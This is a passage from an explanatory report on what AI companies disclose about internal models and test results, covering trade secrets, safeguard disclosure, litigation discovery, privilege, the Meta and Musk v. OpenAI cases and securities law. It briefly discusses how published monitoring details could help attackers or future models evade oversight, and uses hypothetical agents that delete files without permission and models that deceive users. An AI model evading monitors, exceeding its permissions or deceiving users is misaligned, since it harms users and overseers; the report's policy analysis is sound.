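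Trade secret law lets owners take legal action against people who steal or misuse their information, but it doesn't forbid owners from publishing that information themselves. Withholding a trade secret is therefore a company's business decision, unless the information belongs to someone else or is covered by a contract.

### What could a competitor work out?

Computing figures can reveal more than they seem to. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter, an adjustable number inside the model, and each token, a word or piece of a word in the training text. If a company disclosed that training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a competitor guessed that it had used 10 trillion tokens, the competitor could estimate the size of the model:

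6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹³) = 10¹², or one trillion parameters.

Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a company published how many its model uses, a competitor could estimate roughly what the model costs to run and how far the company could cut its price.

How a company divides its computing power can be sensitive too. Charnock and colleagues say figures on this, or information about how an internal model relates to the public ones, could reveal a new training run well before release. Competitors who saw a large shift towards internal research might speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing relative figures instead. A company could set its internal use in January at 100 and report 150 in June, which would show that use had grown by half without giving the number of chips. This protects the company only while the actual amount used in January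 stays secret, because anyone who learned it could work out the rest.

Competitors can learn from an unreleased model's scores how far ahead the company is, and in which subjects. They might then launch a model sooner or move researchers to a neglected area. Customers might also postpone buying the current model. But such scores are not always too sensitive to publish. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic published detailed scores for its Mythos model before release and reported a large improvement in its hacking abilities. However, companies may be more willing to publish scores when they are impressive.

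A product roadmap is the easiest of these documents to justify keeping secret. A competitor that knows a cheaper model is due in March can cut its own prices in February or offer customers long contracts before the model comes out. Safety documents can also contain clues about release dates, so a company has a reason to withhold a sentence about unfinished safeguards for a month or two.

Competition law limits what companies may tell their rivals. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty can apply when competitors exchange plans for prices, output or new products. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another, on request, the latest prices they charged particular customers, even though they had not agreed to charge the same price. AI companies that privately swapped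 roadmaps could face a similar case.

Competition law is a weak reason for hiding safety results from the public, because a company can describe a failed safeguard without mentioning its future prices or launch dates. EU regulators warn that competitors can sometimes use public announcements to coordinate, but they are concerned about announcements of commercial plans.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

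Charnock and colleagues apply both kinds of objection to models that companies use in their own research. They sort possible disclosures into four categories and propose a remedy for the risks in each.

| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main risks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; relation to public models; share of computing power | Reveals research strategy; speeds up competition; testing is a burden | Short delays; relative figures; new scores after major updates or every 90 days |
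| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work people review | Reveals workflows and new uses; attracts criticism | General public descriptions; details for trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; stress tests; scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Exposes weaknesses to attackers; reveals poor safeguards | Redacted public accounts; full documents through secure channels |
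| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to incidents | Reveals poor oversight; lets companies excuse themselves by pointing to weaker competitors | Public summaries; confidential outside reviews |

Safety mitigations can be divided into alignment practices and safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for example by training it to follow written principles. Safeguards catch particular violations, whether by a hostile user or by a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. A company can usually describe its alignment practices without revealing a specific weakness, but a detailed account of a filter or monitoring system may show an attacker what it misses.

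Cryptographers try to design systems that stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about them except the key. The filters on AI models don't yet seem to meet that standard, given how many ways government testers found to bypass them. There is also a risk that future models will learn about a company's monitoring from published descriptions in their training data.

The distinction works better for descriptions of methods than for test results. An attacker learns nothing useful from "We train the model to refuse dangerous requests", but could use a finding that the training fails in one particular kind of conversation, even though that finding also concerns an alignment practice. The company would have reason to fix the failure before publishing the details.

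Companies can get some of the benefits of scrutiny without publishing anything. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could learn about these weaknesses without showing the public how its defences work.

One study recommends that companies start with four disclosures that offer large benefits at little risk: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of public ones, which safeguards they use, and what share of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews. Publishing that share would give competitors little to copy but would tell the public a good deal about how much the company relies on its models. These are reasoned judgments about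 risk, since the study did not measure how much competitors or attackers learn from such disclosures or how much staff time they would take.

### When secrecy protects a reputation

Critics of corporate secrecy object that companies can also use the labels "security" and "trade secret" to hide embarrassing information. The proposed disclosures about governance partly support this objection. Knowing which employees have access to a model might help an attacker, but most of the other risks of these disclosures are to the company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards or poor internal processes. Confidential reviews can spare a company bad publicity, but a regulator may still disapprove of what it finds.

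The law doesn't clearly separate these motives. The introduction to the EU directive says that information has commercial value if its unauthorised disclosure is likely to harm its owner's "business or financial interests". A company could argue that a bad safety result meets that description, because customers might leave if they heard about it. The result's value would then come mainly from keeping customers uninformed, which is much harder to defend than protecting an invention. In the Monsanto case, the Court accepted that health and safety data could be a trade secret, but held that the company could not reasonably expect confidentiality for data it submitted after Congress had provided for disclosure.

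A company may have several possible motives for withholding the same information. The dates that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December could help a foreign laboratory judge how capable a model must be to find the weaknesses, and could help competitors trace the progress of unreleased models. Publishing them would also let the public check whether the companies had reported the weaknesses as promptly as they said. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered most.

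The system cards that Reed and colleagues examined contain clearer examples of omissions that neither security nor competition explains. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores with those of earlier Gemini models, but not with those of human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One comparison is rough because the people took a harder version of the test. The human scores came from published research, so including them could hardly have helped an attacker or a competitor, and leaving them out made the results look less worrying.

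OpenAI's card for its o3 model left out a different kind of context, a note that one of its tests might hide progress. On that test, of solving problems in virology laboratories, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The makers published their recommended method after the card came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it, but a note about the easier version's limits would have revealed no secrets.

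These omissions may have come from haste. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often prepare such documents on tight commercial schedules, with several teams working under pressure. A company can leave the same gap in a system card out of haste or embarrassment, but gaps caused by haste are easier to fix with a checklist.

### What companies can still publish

The STREAM standard is such a checklist. Its 28 criteria cover what danger a test is meant to measure, how many questions it has, how graders marked the answers, which version of the model was tested, and how people performed on the same test. They also cover how certain the results are and whether anyone seriously disagreed about their meaning. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample responses to the criteria and found that many took only a few sentences.

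Most of this information is of little use to attackers. For a test of laboratory skills, a company could publish the number of questions, the average score with its margin of error, the experts' average, and the score below which it would conclude that the model lacks the skills. It could keep the questions and answers private, except for one redacted sample. Readers would have some basis for judging the company's conclusion without learning how to make anything dangerous.

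Reed and colleagues compared the three system cards with this standard, choosing these cards, from the spring of 2025, because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one card. But OpenAI's best result on any one test was 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. If one company has published a detail without obvious harm, a competitor needs a specific reason to leave it out, such as an unusually dangerous test.

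None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria, which included sample questions, full details of how testers got the best performance from the model, and a statement of what evidence would disprove the company's conclusion. The testing methods might contain techniques that competitors could copy, so a company may have good reason to publish only a summary of them. Sample questions need careful redaction, but McCaslin and colleagues cite one that OpenAI had already published in 2024. A statement of what evidence would disprove the company's conclusion seems unlikely to help a competitor or an attacker.

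Companies can release some details later. They can publish a software flaw once users have installed the fix, a roadmap once the products are on sale, and the questions from an ordinary programming test once they have replaced it. Instructions for making a biological weapon remain dangerous, so the parts of a test that contain them may have to stay private permanently.

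## How does the prospect of a lawsuit affect what is written and published?

An AI company that keeps a test result from the public may still have to hand it to someone who sues. Staff who know this may choose their words more carefully, avoid putting a concern in writing, or advise against publishing a finding. Companies can legally withhold some internal documents from their opponents in court, but these rarely include ordinary test results.

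### How an internal test becomes evidence

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that manages office files. An engineer writes a memo reporting that the agent deleted files without permission in 3 of 200 test runs, and recommends a one-month delay. The company releases the agent on schedule. Six months later, the agent deletes some of a clinic's medication records, and a patient who receives the wrong dose sues the company for negligence in a US federal court.

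The company must start preserving relevant documents as soon as it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if the patient hasn't filed one yet. Its lawyers tell staff to keep all messages about the agent and turn off automatic deletion. If the company permanently loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, Rule 37 of the federal court rules lets the judge order a remedy. If the company meant to deprive the patient of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to the company.

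When no dispute is expected, a company can usually delete documents lawfully unless another rule requires it to keep them. Thomson Reuters' *Top 10 tips for building a document retention policy* (2016) recommends a clear policy on which documents to keep and which to destroy. If that policy erases chat messages after 30 days, the engineers' discussion of the memorandum may be deleted long before the patient is hurt.

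The patient's complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, or the judge will dismiss the case before discovery begins. The patient hasn't yet seen the memorandum and has to rely on public information, so anything the company has published about the dangers of its agents helps the patient. Anthropic warned investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

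A public warning can help a claimant show that the company foresaw a danger, but it can also help the company show that it warned users. Saying nothing in public protects the company less than it might seem to, because its internal files probably contain the same knowledge, and the claimant can demand them once the case goes ahead.

In discovery, the patient's lawyers can ask for any documents that bear on the claim, within limits of cost and proportion. According to a guide from ACC, an association of in-house lawyers, these may include drafts, handwritten notes, text messages, voicemails and internal chat. The company's lawyers search the files, hand over what the rules require and list what they are withholding as privileged. The patient's lawyers find the memorandum and question the engineer under oath.

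At trial, the patient can use the memorandum against the company even if every executive disagreed with it, because an employee wrote it about their own work. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The memorandum helps with the first part because it shows that the company knew of the danger and could have waited a month as a precaution. A lawyer might also point out that, if the test resembled real use, 3 failures in 200 (1.5%) would mean 150 failures a day for an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day. But the memorandum doesn't prove that the fault it describes caused the injury.

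The patient may also ask for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct rather than repay a loss. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The patient would generally have to connect that conduct to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. This requirement gives the company a legal reason to keep the memorandum from its executives, even though they could delay the release. Anthropic's policy of sending its risk reports to the board along with the internal criticism therefore creates a legal risk.

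If the company had delayed the release and fixed the fault, the same memorandum would have been good evidence of its care. Not running the test is not a reliable defence, because a company could face a claim that it should have run it. Fear of lawsuits may still discourage testing, as the economic models of disclosure suggest.

### What a company can withhold

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get legal advice. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976, the drug company Upjohn learned that a foreign subsidiary had paid government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed employees. When the tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes, Upjohn refused.

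A lower court had limited attorney-client privilege to the senior people who would act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court extended it to other employees, because junior and middle managers often have the information that lawyers need. But the Court held that the privilege covers communications, not the underlying facts. The government could still question Upjohn's employees about the payments, and had already interviewed about 25 of them.

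In the example of the AI agent, the patient could obtain the test records and ask the engineer how many runs ended in deleted files, but could not normally obtain an email in which the engineer asked a company lawyer whether those deletions would make the company liable. A protected document stays protected even when it contains facts. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn’s Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who assumed otherwise and cited *Upjohn* when seeking the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint.

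Sending a document through the legal department doesn't necessarily make it privileged. In a copyright case about Meta's AI training data, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined internal records that Meta had redacted. A non-lawyer had changed the status of one item to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but the text that followed contained no legal advice or request for it. The court ordered Meta to reveal that text because the employee was only carrying out a business compliance policy. An AI company that labelled every safety evaluation "legal review" would probably face the same objection.

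Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege in that an opponent can get the documents by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot get equivalent material without undue hardship. The lawyers' opinions and legal theories have stronger protection. If the company's lawyers ordered a new test of the agent after the patient's injury, the results might qualify. The test before release would not, because the company ran it for ordinary business reasons.

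US government agencies have a further protection, the deliberative process privilege. It lets them withhold advice and recommendations that officials wrote before a decision, although it usually doesn't cover purely factual material and a court can sometimes override it. If officials disagreed in writing about whether a model was safe, their agency could often keep the drafts private. An AI company can't withhold its decision papers from a court merely because they record a debate.

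### The privilege for self-critical analysis

Companies have asked courts to recognise a privilege for candid reviews of their own conduct. Sills Cummis (2007), a law firm, traces this privilege to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington protected the minutes of meetings where doctors criticised their hospital's care. The court was concerned that doctors would speak less freely if patients' lawyers could read the minutes.

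Foley's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* gives a common version of the test. The company must have critically analyzed itself, expected the analysis to stay confidential, and kept it confidential since. The public must have a strong interest in the free flow of that kind of information, and discovery must be likely to reduce the flow. A red-team report could meet most of these conditions, but the last would be difficult because an AI company needs red-teaming to find faults in its product whether or not a court might later see the report.

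Judges have mostly been unwilling to apply the self-critical analysis privilege. In 1980 a federal appeals court observed that courts tended to accept that the privilege might exist, then find a reason why the documents before them didn't qualify. Sills Cummis adds that *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), a Supreme Court case about academic peer review, further discouraged many lower courts. According to USLegal's *Self-Critical-Analysis Privilege Law and Legal Definition*, most courts have refused to extend the privilege beyond medical peer review. In one exception, a New Jersey judge in 2006 protected a report that accountants had written to help a company follow the rules on marketing prescription drugs.

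A case about a cruise operator is closer to an AI company's situation. In 1990, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii considered an order that shielded the minutes of the operator's safety committee from an injured worker. The federal appeals court rejected that protection in 1992. It reasoned that companies have strong reasons to review safety anyway, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits, and rarely stop because an opponent might read the results.

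A legislature can create a privilege where judges won't, but a company may lose it by mixing protected reviews with other work. Health Law Weekly's *New Jersey Supreme Court Rejects Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* (2024) describes two health care facilities that tried to withhold incident reports under a state patient safety law. The court ruled against them because their safety committees served several purposes. The same problem applies to AI risk reports, which companies use to decide on releases, satisfy regulators and reassure the public.

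### Meta's research on young users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has faced thousands of claims that it designed its products to be addictive and knew that they harmed young people. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence that Meta knew came from its internal research. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group that summarised the plaintiffs' filings, highlights a 2018 survey of 20,000 American Facebook users. Meta's researchers found some level of social media addiction in 58% of them, mild in 55% and severe in 3.1%. A plaintiff's lawyer would naturally quote the 58% figure, while Meta's lawyer would quote the 3.1%.

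The filings also quote internal chats. According to Tech Oversight, an employee wrote in one that targeting 11-year-olds "feels like tobacco companies a couple decades ago". A jury may remember this remark longer than the survey, even though it is one employee's opinion rather than data.

The first of these cases to reach a verdict in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents containing statements by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The companies replied that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems.

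On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta. They also found malice and added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. The jury had other evidence besides the documents, so how much the documents contributed can't be determined from the verdict. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

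Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million, a small sum for the company. But The Washington Times (2026) counted more than 1,600 plaintiffs in the same group of California cases and over 2,300 cases pending in federal court. Plaintiffs can often reuse the same internal documents, so even a memorandum that adds little to the cost of each case can be expensive in total.

Meta faced larger sums in cases brought by states. The Independent's *Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial* (2026) notes that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. In August, a court in New Mexico ordered it to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people. Later that month, Meta ended a trial against other states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with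 states in landmark trial* (2026) gives the number of states as 47, while Law360's *In re* listing gives 29. On 30 October, Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported another settlement partway through a trial, though neither settlement establishes that the allegations were true.

### Did Meta's lawyers limit the research?

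The lawsuits also produced evidence about how fear of lawsuits had affected the research. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 and began receiving the company's documents in January 2024. Four of them contained researchers' accounts of advice from Meta's lawyers between November 2022 and July 2023. When the District pointed out that the documents might be privileged, Meta asked for them back.

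The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, of 23 October 2025, describes four Meta documents. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta's knowledge of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The fourth discussed advice on a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

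Judge Yvonne Williams assumed that the documents were privileged but applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime or fraud. In the District, the exception also covers some other serious misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability in litigation already under way. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and she expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports Meta's reply that these were routine and appropriate discussions with lawyers.

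Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and both reached the opposite conclusion. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, sets out their reasoning. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed, so nobody had irreversibly altered the evidence. The state court held that lawyers' advice on the direction of future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it stays privileged, as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

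The courts disagreed about what counts as misconduct. Under the California rulings, a lawyer can advise a company not to study a danger or publish a finding, and the advice can remain secret. Opponents may still tell a jury that the company chose not to do the research. Judge Williams treated an attempt to obscure liability as enough to remove the privilege, even without proof that anyone had destroyed a document. The Chamber objects that this standard could cover almost any advice on reducing legal risk.

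In July 2026 the District's appeals court refused to overturn the order. The court said it could intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the judge's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). Because this standard is so demanding, the refusal does not mean the court fully agreed with Judge Williams.

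A later federal order shows how courts can separate research from legal advice about it. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) describes a slide deck that Meta's lawyers had urged an employee to change. On 18 May a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the original version but let the company withhold the lawyers' messages. The plaintiffs could compare the original slides with the edited ones, but not see the lawyers' reasons for the changes.

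Privilege may not protect lawyers' business advice. Meta tried to prevent a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pressed for changes to research findings. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude all of the testimony. She said she would not enforce a privilege claim for "a lawyer with a business hat on", according to the Daily Journal. Legal and business advice are hard to separate when the same lawyer worries about both a lawsuit and bad publicity.

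A company can also publicly contradict privileged advice without losing the privilege. In October 2021 a senior Meta executive denied in an interview that the company buried research it had commissioned when the results were unwelcome. The District argued that this denial cost Meta its right to keep the lawyers' advice private. Judge Williams rejected that argument because the interview had not revealed any legal advice and Meta had not used it to gain an advantage in court.

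### The private notes in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Discovery can also expose private writing about a company's strategy. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money when it was a nonprofit, sued it in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed another in federal court in August, accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its founding promises. The litigation made public years of emails among the founders, along with personal notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

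In November 2017, while considering what to tell Musk about OpenAI's future, Brockman wrote in his notes that claiming to be committed to the nonprofit would turn out to be a lie if they made it a for-profit company three months later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the notes in January 2026 when deciding that a jury should hear Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI published longer extracts and accused Musk's side of taking fragments out of context.

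Both readings are possible because private notes often record a person's doubts before a decision. These notes may be better evidence of what someone feared or considered than of what the company finally intended. A court can still find them important, since Musk's claims depended partly on what the founders meant when they made their promises.

In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified about a 52-page memorandum criticising Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever had sent it to independent board members in 2023 using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak, but it still came up in the litigation. His precaution shows that a person can want to put serious concerns in writing without leaving a lasting record, although his stated fear was not of a lawsuit.

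### Does privacy make people more honest?

Defenders of privilege argue that people say less when an opponent may read their words. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court repeated a warning from 1947 that if lawyers had to hand over their files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The government argued that companies would consult lawyers even without the privilege, to avoid liability, but the Court answered that their investigations would be less thorough. It also said that an opponent who can't see a privileged conversation is no worse off than if the conversation had never happened.

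In a New Jersey dispute, doctors' groups made a similar case for medical reviews, arguing that fear of punishment keeps health workers silent about mistakes, according to the AMA's *Don't turn back clock on peer-review confidentiality*. An AI engineer could be just as reluctant to write that a colleague's safeguard was badly designed.

The Chamber adds that careless wording can mislead a jury. An employee without legal training may write "this is negligence" about a fault that breaks no law, or present a guess as the company's conclusion. A lawyer may improve the document by asking the employee to separate facts from opinions, but could also remove an accurate warning. Outsiders who see only the final version wouldn't know which had happened.

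Critics reply that confidentiality also protects people who want to hide what they know. The lower court in *Upjohn* feared that a broad privilege would encourage executives to ignore unpleasant facts and create a "zone of silence". The advice in the Meta documents fits that concern better than the hope that lawyers will talk their clients out of misconduct. And if lawyers stop a company from doing a study, the rule that facts remain open to discovery does little to help an opponent, because there are no findings to obtain.

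The argument for privacy is strongest when people wouldn't have the conversation without protection, as when an engineer asks a lawyer whether to report a dangerous fault. It is weaker for tests that a company needs to build its product. An engineer can't repair an agent that deletes files without knowing when it deletes them, so the company will probably run the tests whether or not privilege protects the results. Opinions about those results are easier to keep out of writing. An engineer who would have written "I don't think we should release this" can say it in a meeting instead, and executives who receive only the table of results may miss the objection.

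### Do companies write less because of lawsuits?

There is good evidence that lawyers try to change what employees write. The ACC guide tells companies to train staff to write "smart" documents and avoid "bad" ones. Maskin (2012) gave similar advice in *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance*, at a seminar on avoiding harmful internal documents. The Chamber's brief quotes a legal handbook that goes further and suggests telling managers to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". This advice shows what lawyers want, but not how often employees follow it or whether they leave out speculation or important warnings.

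The Chamber also predicts that companies will "self-censor internal or external communications" if privilege becomes less certain. It gives no figures, and its members would benefit from a broad privilege. The Supreme Court's warning about unwritten documents was likewise a judgment about how lawyers behave, not a measurement.

The four Meta documents are more direct evidence, since researchers wrote at the time that lawyers wanted to limit particular studies because of lawsuits. But they come from one company that was already in litigation, and the judges who read them disagreed about their significance. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) notes that the first ruling did not address whether Meta followed the lawyers' advice.

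Measuring the effect is difficult because researchers can't count memos that nobody wrote. They could check whether hospital staff report more errors in states that give medical reviews stronger legal protection. Even a clear result might not apply to AI companies, which face different laws and have commercial reasons to test. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't stop every company from publishing criticism of itself. Anthropic has published its own model's criticisms of its risk assessment, despite warning investors that such statements could be used against it. Nobody outside the company knows what it would have published without that threat.

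## What must a company tell its investors?

Investors can lose money when an AI model fails its internal tests, but owning shares doesn't entitle them to see the results. US securities law requires some companies to describe their business, finances and main risks, and it forbids every company to deceive people who buy or sell its shares. How much a company must disclose depends on whether it is private, going public, or already listed on a stock exchange.

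### When is a fact material?

Almost all of these duties apply only to material information. The Supreme Court set the standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what TSC should have told shareholders before they voted on selling its assets. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the Court said, a material fact would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's test, which asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important, because it feared this looser test would lead managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

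Materiality is harder to judge when an event may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who sold before the merger became public missed the higher price. The Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect on the company would be.

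Suppose investors value an AI company at $200 billion, partly because they expect a new model in October. Cancelling the model would cut that value by $20 billion. In August, internal tests show the model deceiving its users.

| Date | What the company knows | Chance of cancelling | Chance × loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | One test has gone badly | 5% | $1 billion | 0.5% |
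| 20 August | Repeat tests confirm the problem | 40% | $8 billion | 4% |
| 10 September | Attempts to fix it have failed | 80% | $16 billion | 8% |
| 25 September | Executives cancel the model | 100% | $20 billion | 10% |

The Court set no minimum probability for materiality, and a judge would consider all the circumstances as well as the arithmetic. Still, a company could reasonably treat the 1 August result as immaterial but would find that hard to defend on 10 September. An unlikely disaster can also be material. A 1% chance of an accident that would destroy the company has an expected cost of $2 billion, twice that of the first bad test.

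A company can't dismiss a result as immaterial just because the evidence falls short of statistical significance. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx, which got about 70% of its sales from the cold remedy Zicam, had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to make statistical significance the test, because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence and investors know it. An AI company that saw a handful of alarming failures in a small test could not call them immaterial solely because the sample was small.

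But a company doesn't have to publish a fact just because it is material. The Court wrote in *Basic* that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". On 10 September, the company in the example might know something that would move its share price by 8% and still be free to say nothing that day.

### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers private share sales as well as stock market trades. Part (b), quoted in Manatt's *The Bounds of Silence*, prohibits making untrue statements of material fact and omitting material facts needed to make the company's statements "not misleading".

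Courts used to disagree about whether a company could break part (b) by saying nothing. Katten, a law firm, lists three federal appeals courts that had rejected such claims, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, had allowed them. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and new international shipping rules were going to reduce demand for it. Moab, an investor, sued because Macquarie had not disclosed this risk, although SEC rules require listed companies to describe known trends that could affect their income.

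The Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not breach Rule 10b-5(b), even when another SEC rule required the missing information. Justice Sotomayor's opinion compares a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them a half-truth, that he had dessert.

If the AI company has never told investors when its next model will come out, it can keep the failed repairs to itself without breaching part (b). If it tells them on 10 September that development is "progressing well", it has probably told a half-truth, though the Court did not explain exactly when a statement becomes misleading. The Court also left open whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes could apply to pure omissions.

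The ruling limits investor lawsuits more than it limits the SEC. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules, and investors can still sue if a company omits information those rules require and the omission makes its other statements misleading. Investors must also show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it, and that this caused their loss.

Companies often phrase safety claims as opinions, which makes a half-truth harder to prove. In *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court explained that a company's statement that it believed its contracts were lawful could mislead investors if it had never asked a lawyer, or if its lawyer had advised the opposite. Investors assume that the company has some reasonable basis for its opinion, though not that every employee agrees. "We believe our safeguards are effective" could therefore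 mislead if the company had run no tests or if its own red team had reached the opposite conclusion, but one engineer's dissent would usually not be enough. Courts tend to treat vaguer statements, such as "safety is our highest priority", as ordinary promotion that no reasonable investor relies on.

### What a private company can keep to itself

A private company that sells shares only to wealthy or professional investors generally has to give them only the documents it has agreed to provide. If it pays employees more than $10 million in shares in a year, federal rules require it to give them financial statements and a description of the risks, but it does not have to publish these documents.

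Outsiders can sometimes learn about a private company from other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings from 1 January to 17 July 2026 that named Anthropic, before Anthropic had publicly filed its own prospectus. Listed companies have reason to report stakes in an important private company or large contracts with it, but few of them would know its test results, and any that did would probably have agreed to keep them confidential.

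A company can also begin an initial public offering by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its filing. When Anthropic did this in June 2026, it announced little more than that it had submitted a draft and had not yet set the number of shares or the price. The SEC rule that allows such announcements before a public filing limits their contents, because regulators don't want companies to promote their shares before investors can read the prospectus. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that the company must publish the filing and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Readers can then compare the drafts to see what the company added or removed.

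### Selling shares to the public for the first time

A company faces a much greater risk of liability for omissions in a prospectus than under Rule 10b-5. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. It makes a company liable for omitting a material fact that the rules required it to include, even if nothing it did say was misleading. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the Supreme Court contrasted Section 11 with Rule 10b-5 in *Macquarie*.

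Buyers suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus. A buyer who paid $50 a share in the offering and sold at $35 before suing can claim up to $15 a share. If buyers of 100 million shares did the same, the claims could total $1.5 billion. The company can reduce the damages by proving that something other than the omission made the price fall.

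Directors and the banks that sell the shares have a defence if they made a reasonable investigation, so they and their lawyers have a strong reason to ask an AI company in confidence about bad test results before the offering. The SEC reviews the filing but doesn't vouch for it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

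The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what the filing must cover, and several of its items could reach AI testing.

**Business description (Item 101).** A company must describe its products and, if material, the progress of new ones. An AI company that depends on regularly releasing new models will usually have to disclose this, but it can do so without naming the models or giving dates.

**Legal proceedings (Item 103).** A company must describe major lawsuits against it and any that it knows a government is considering. It generally doesn't have to describe a damages claim unless the claim exceeds 10% of the company's current assets. If a lawsuit concerns a model's behaviour, investors learn what the other side alleges but don't see the results of the company's own tests.

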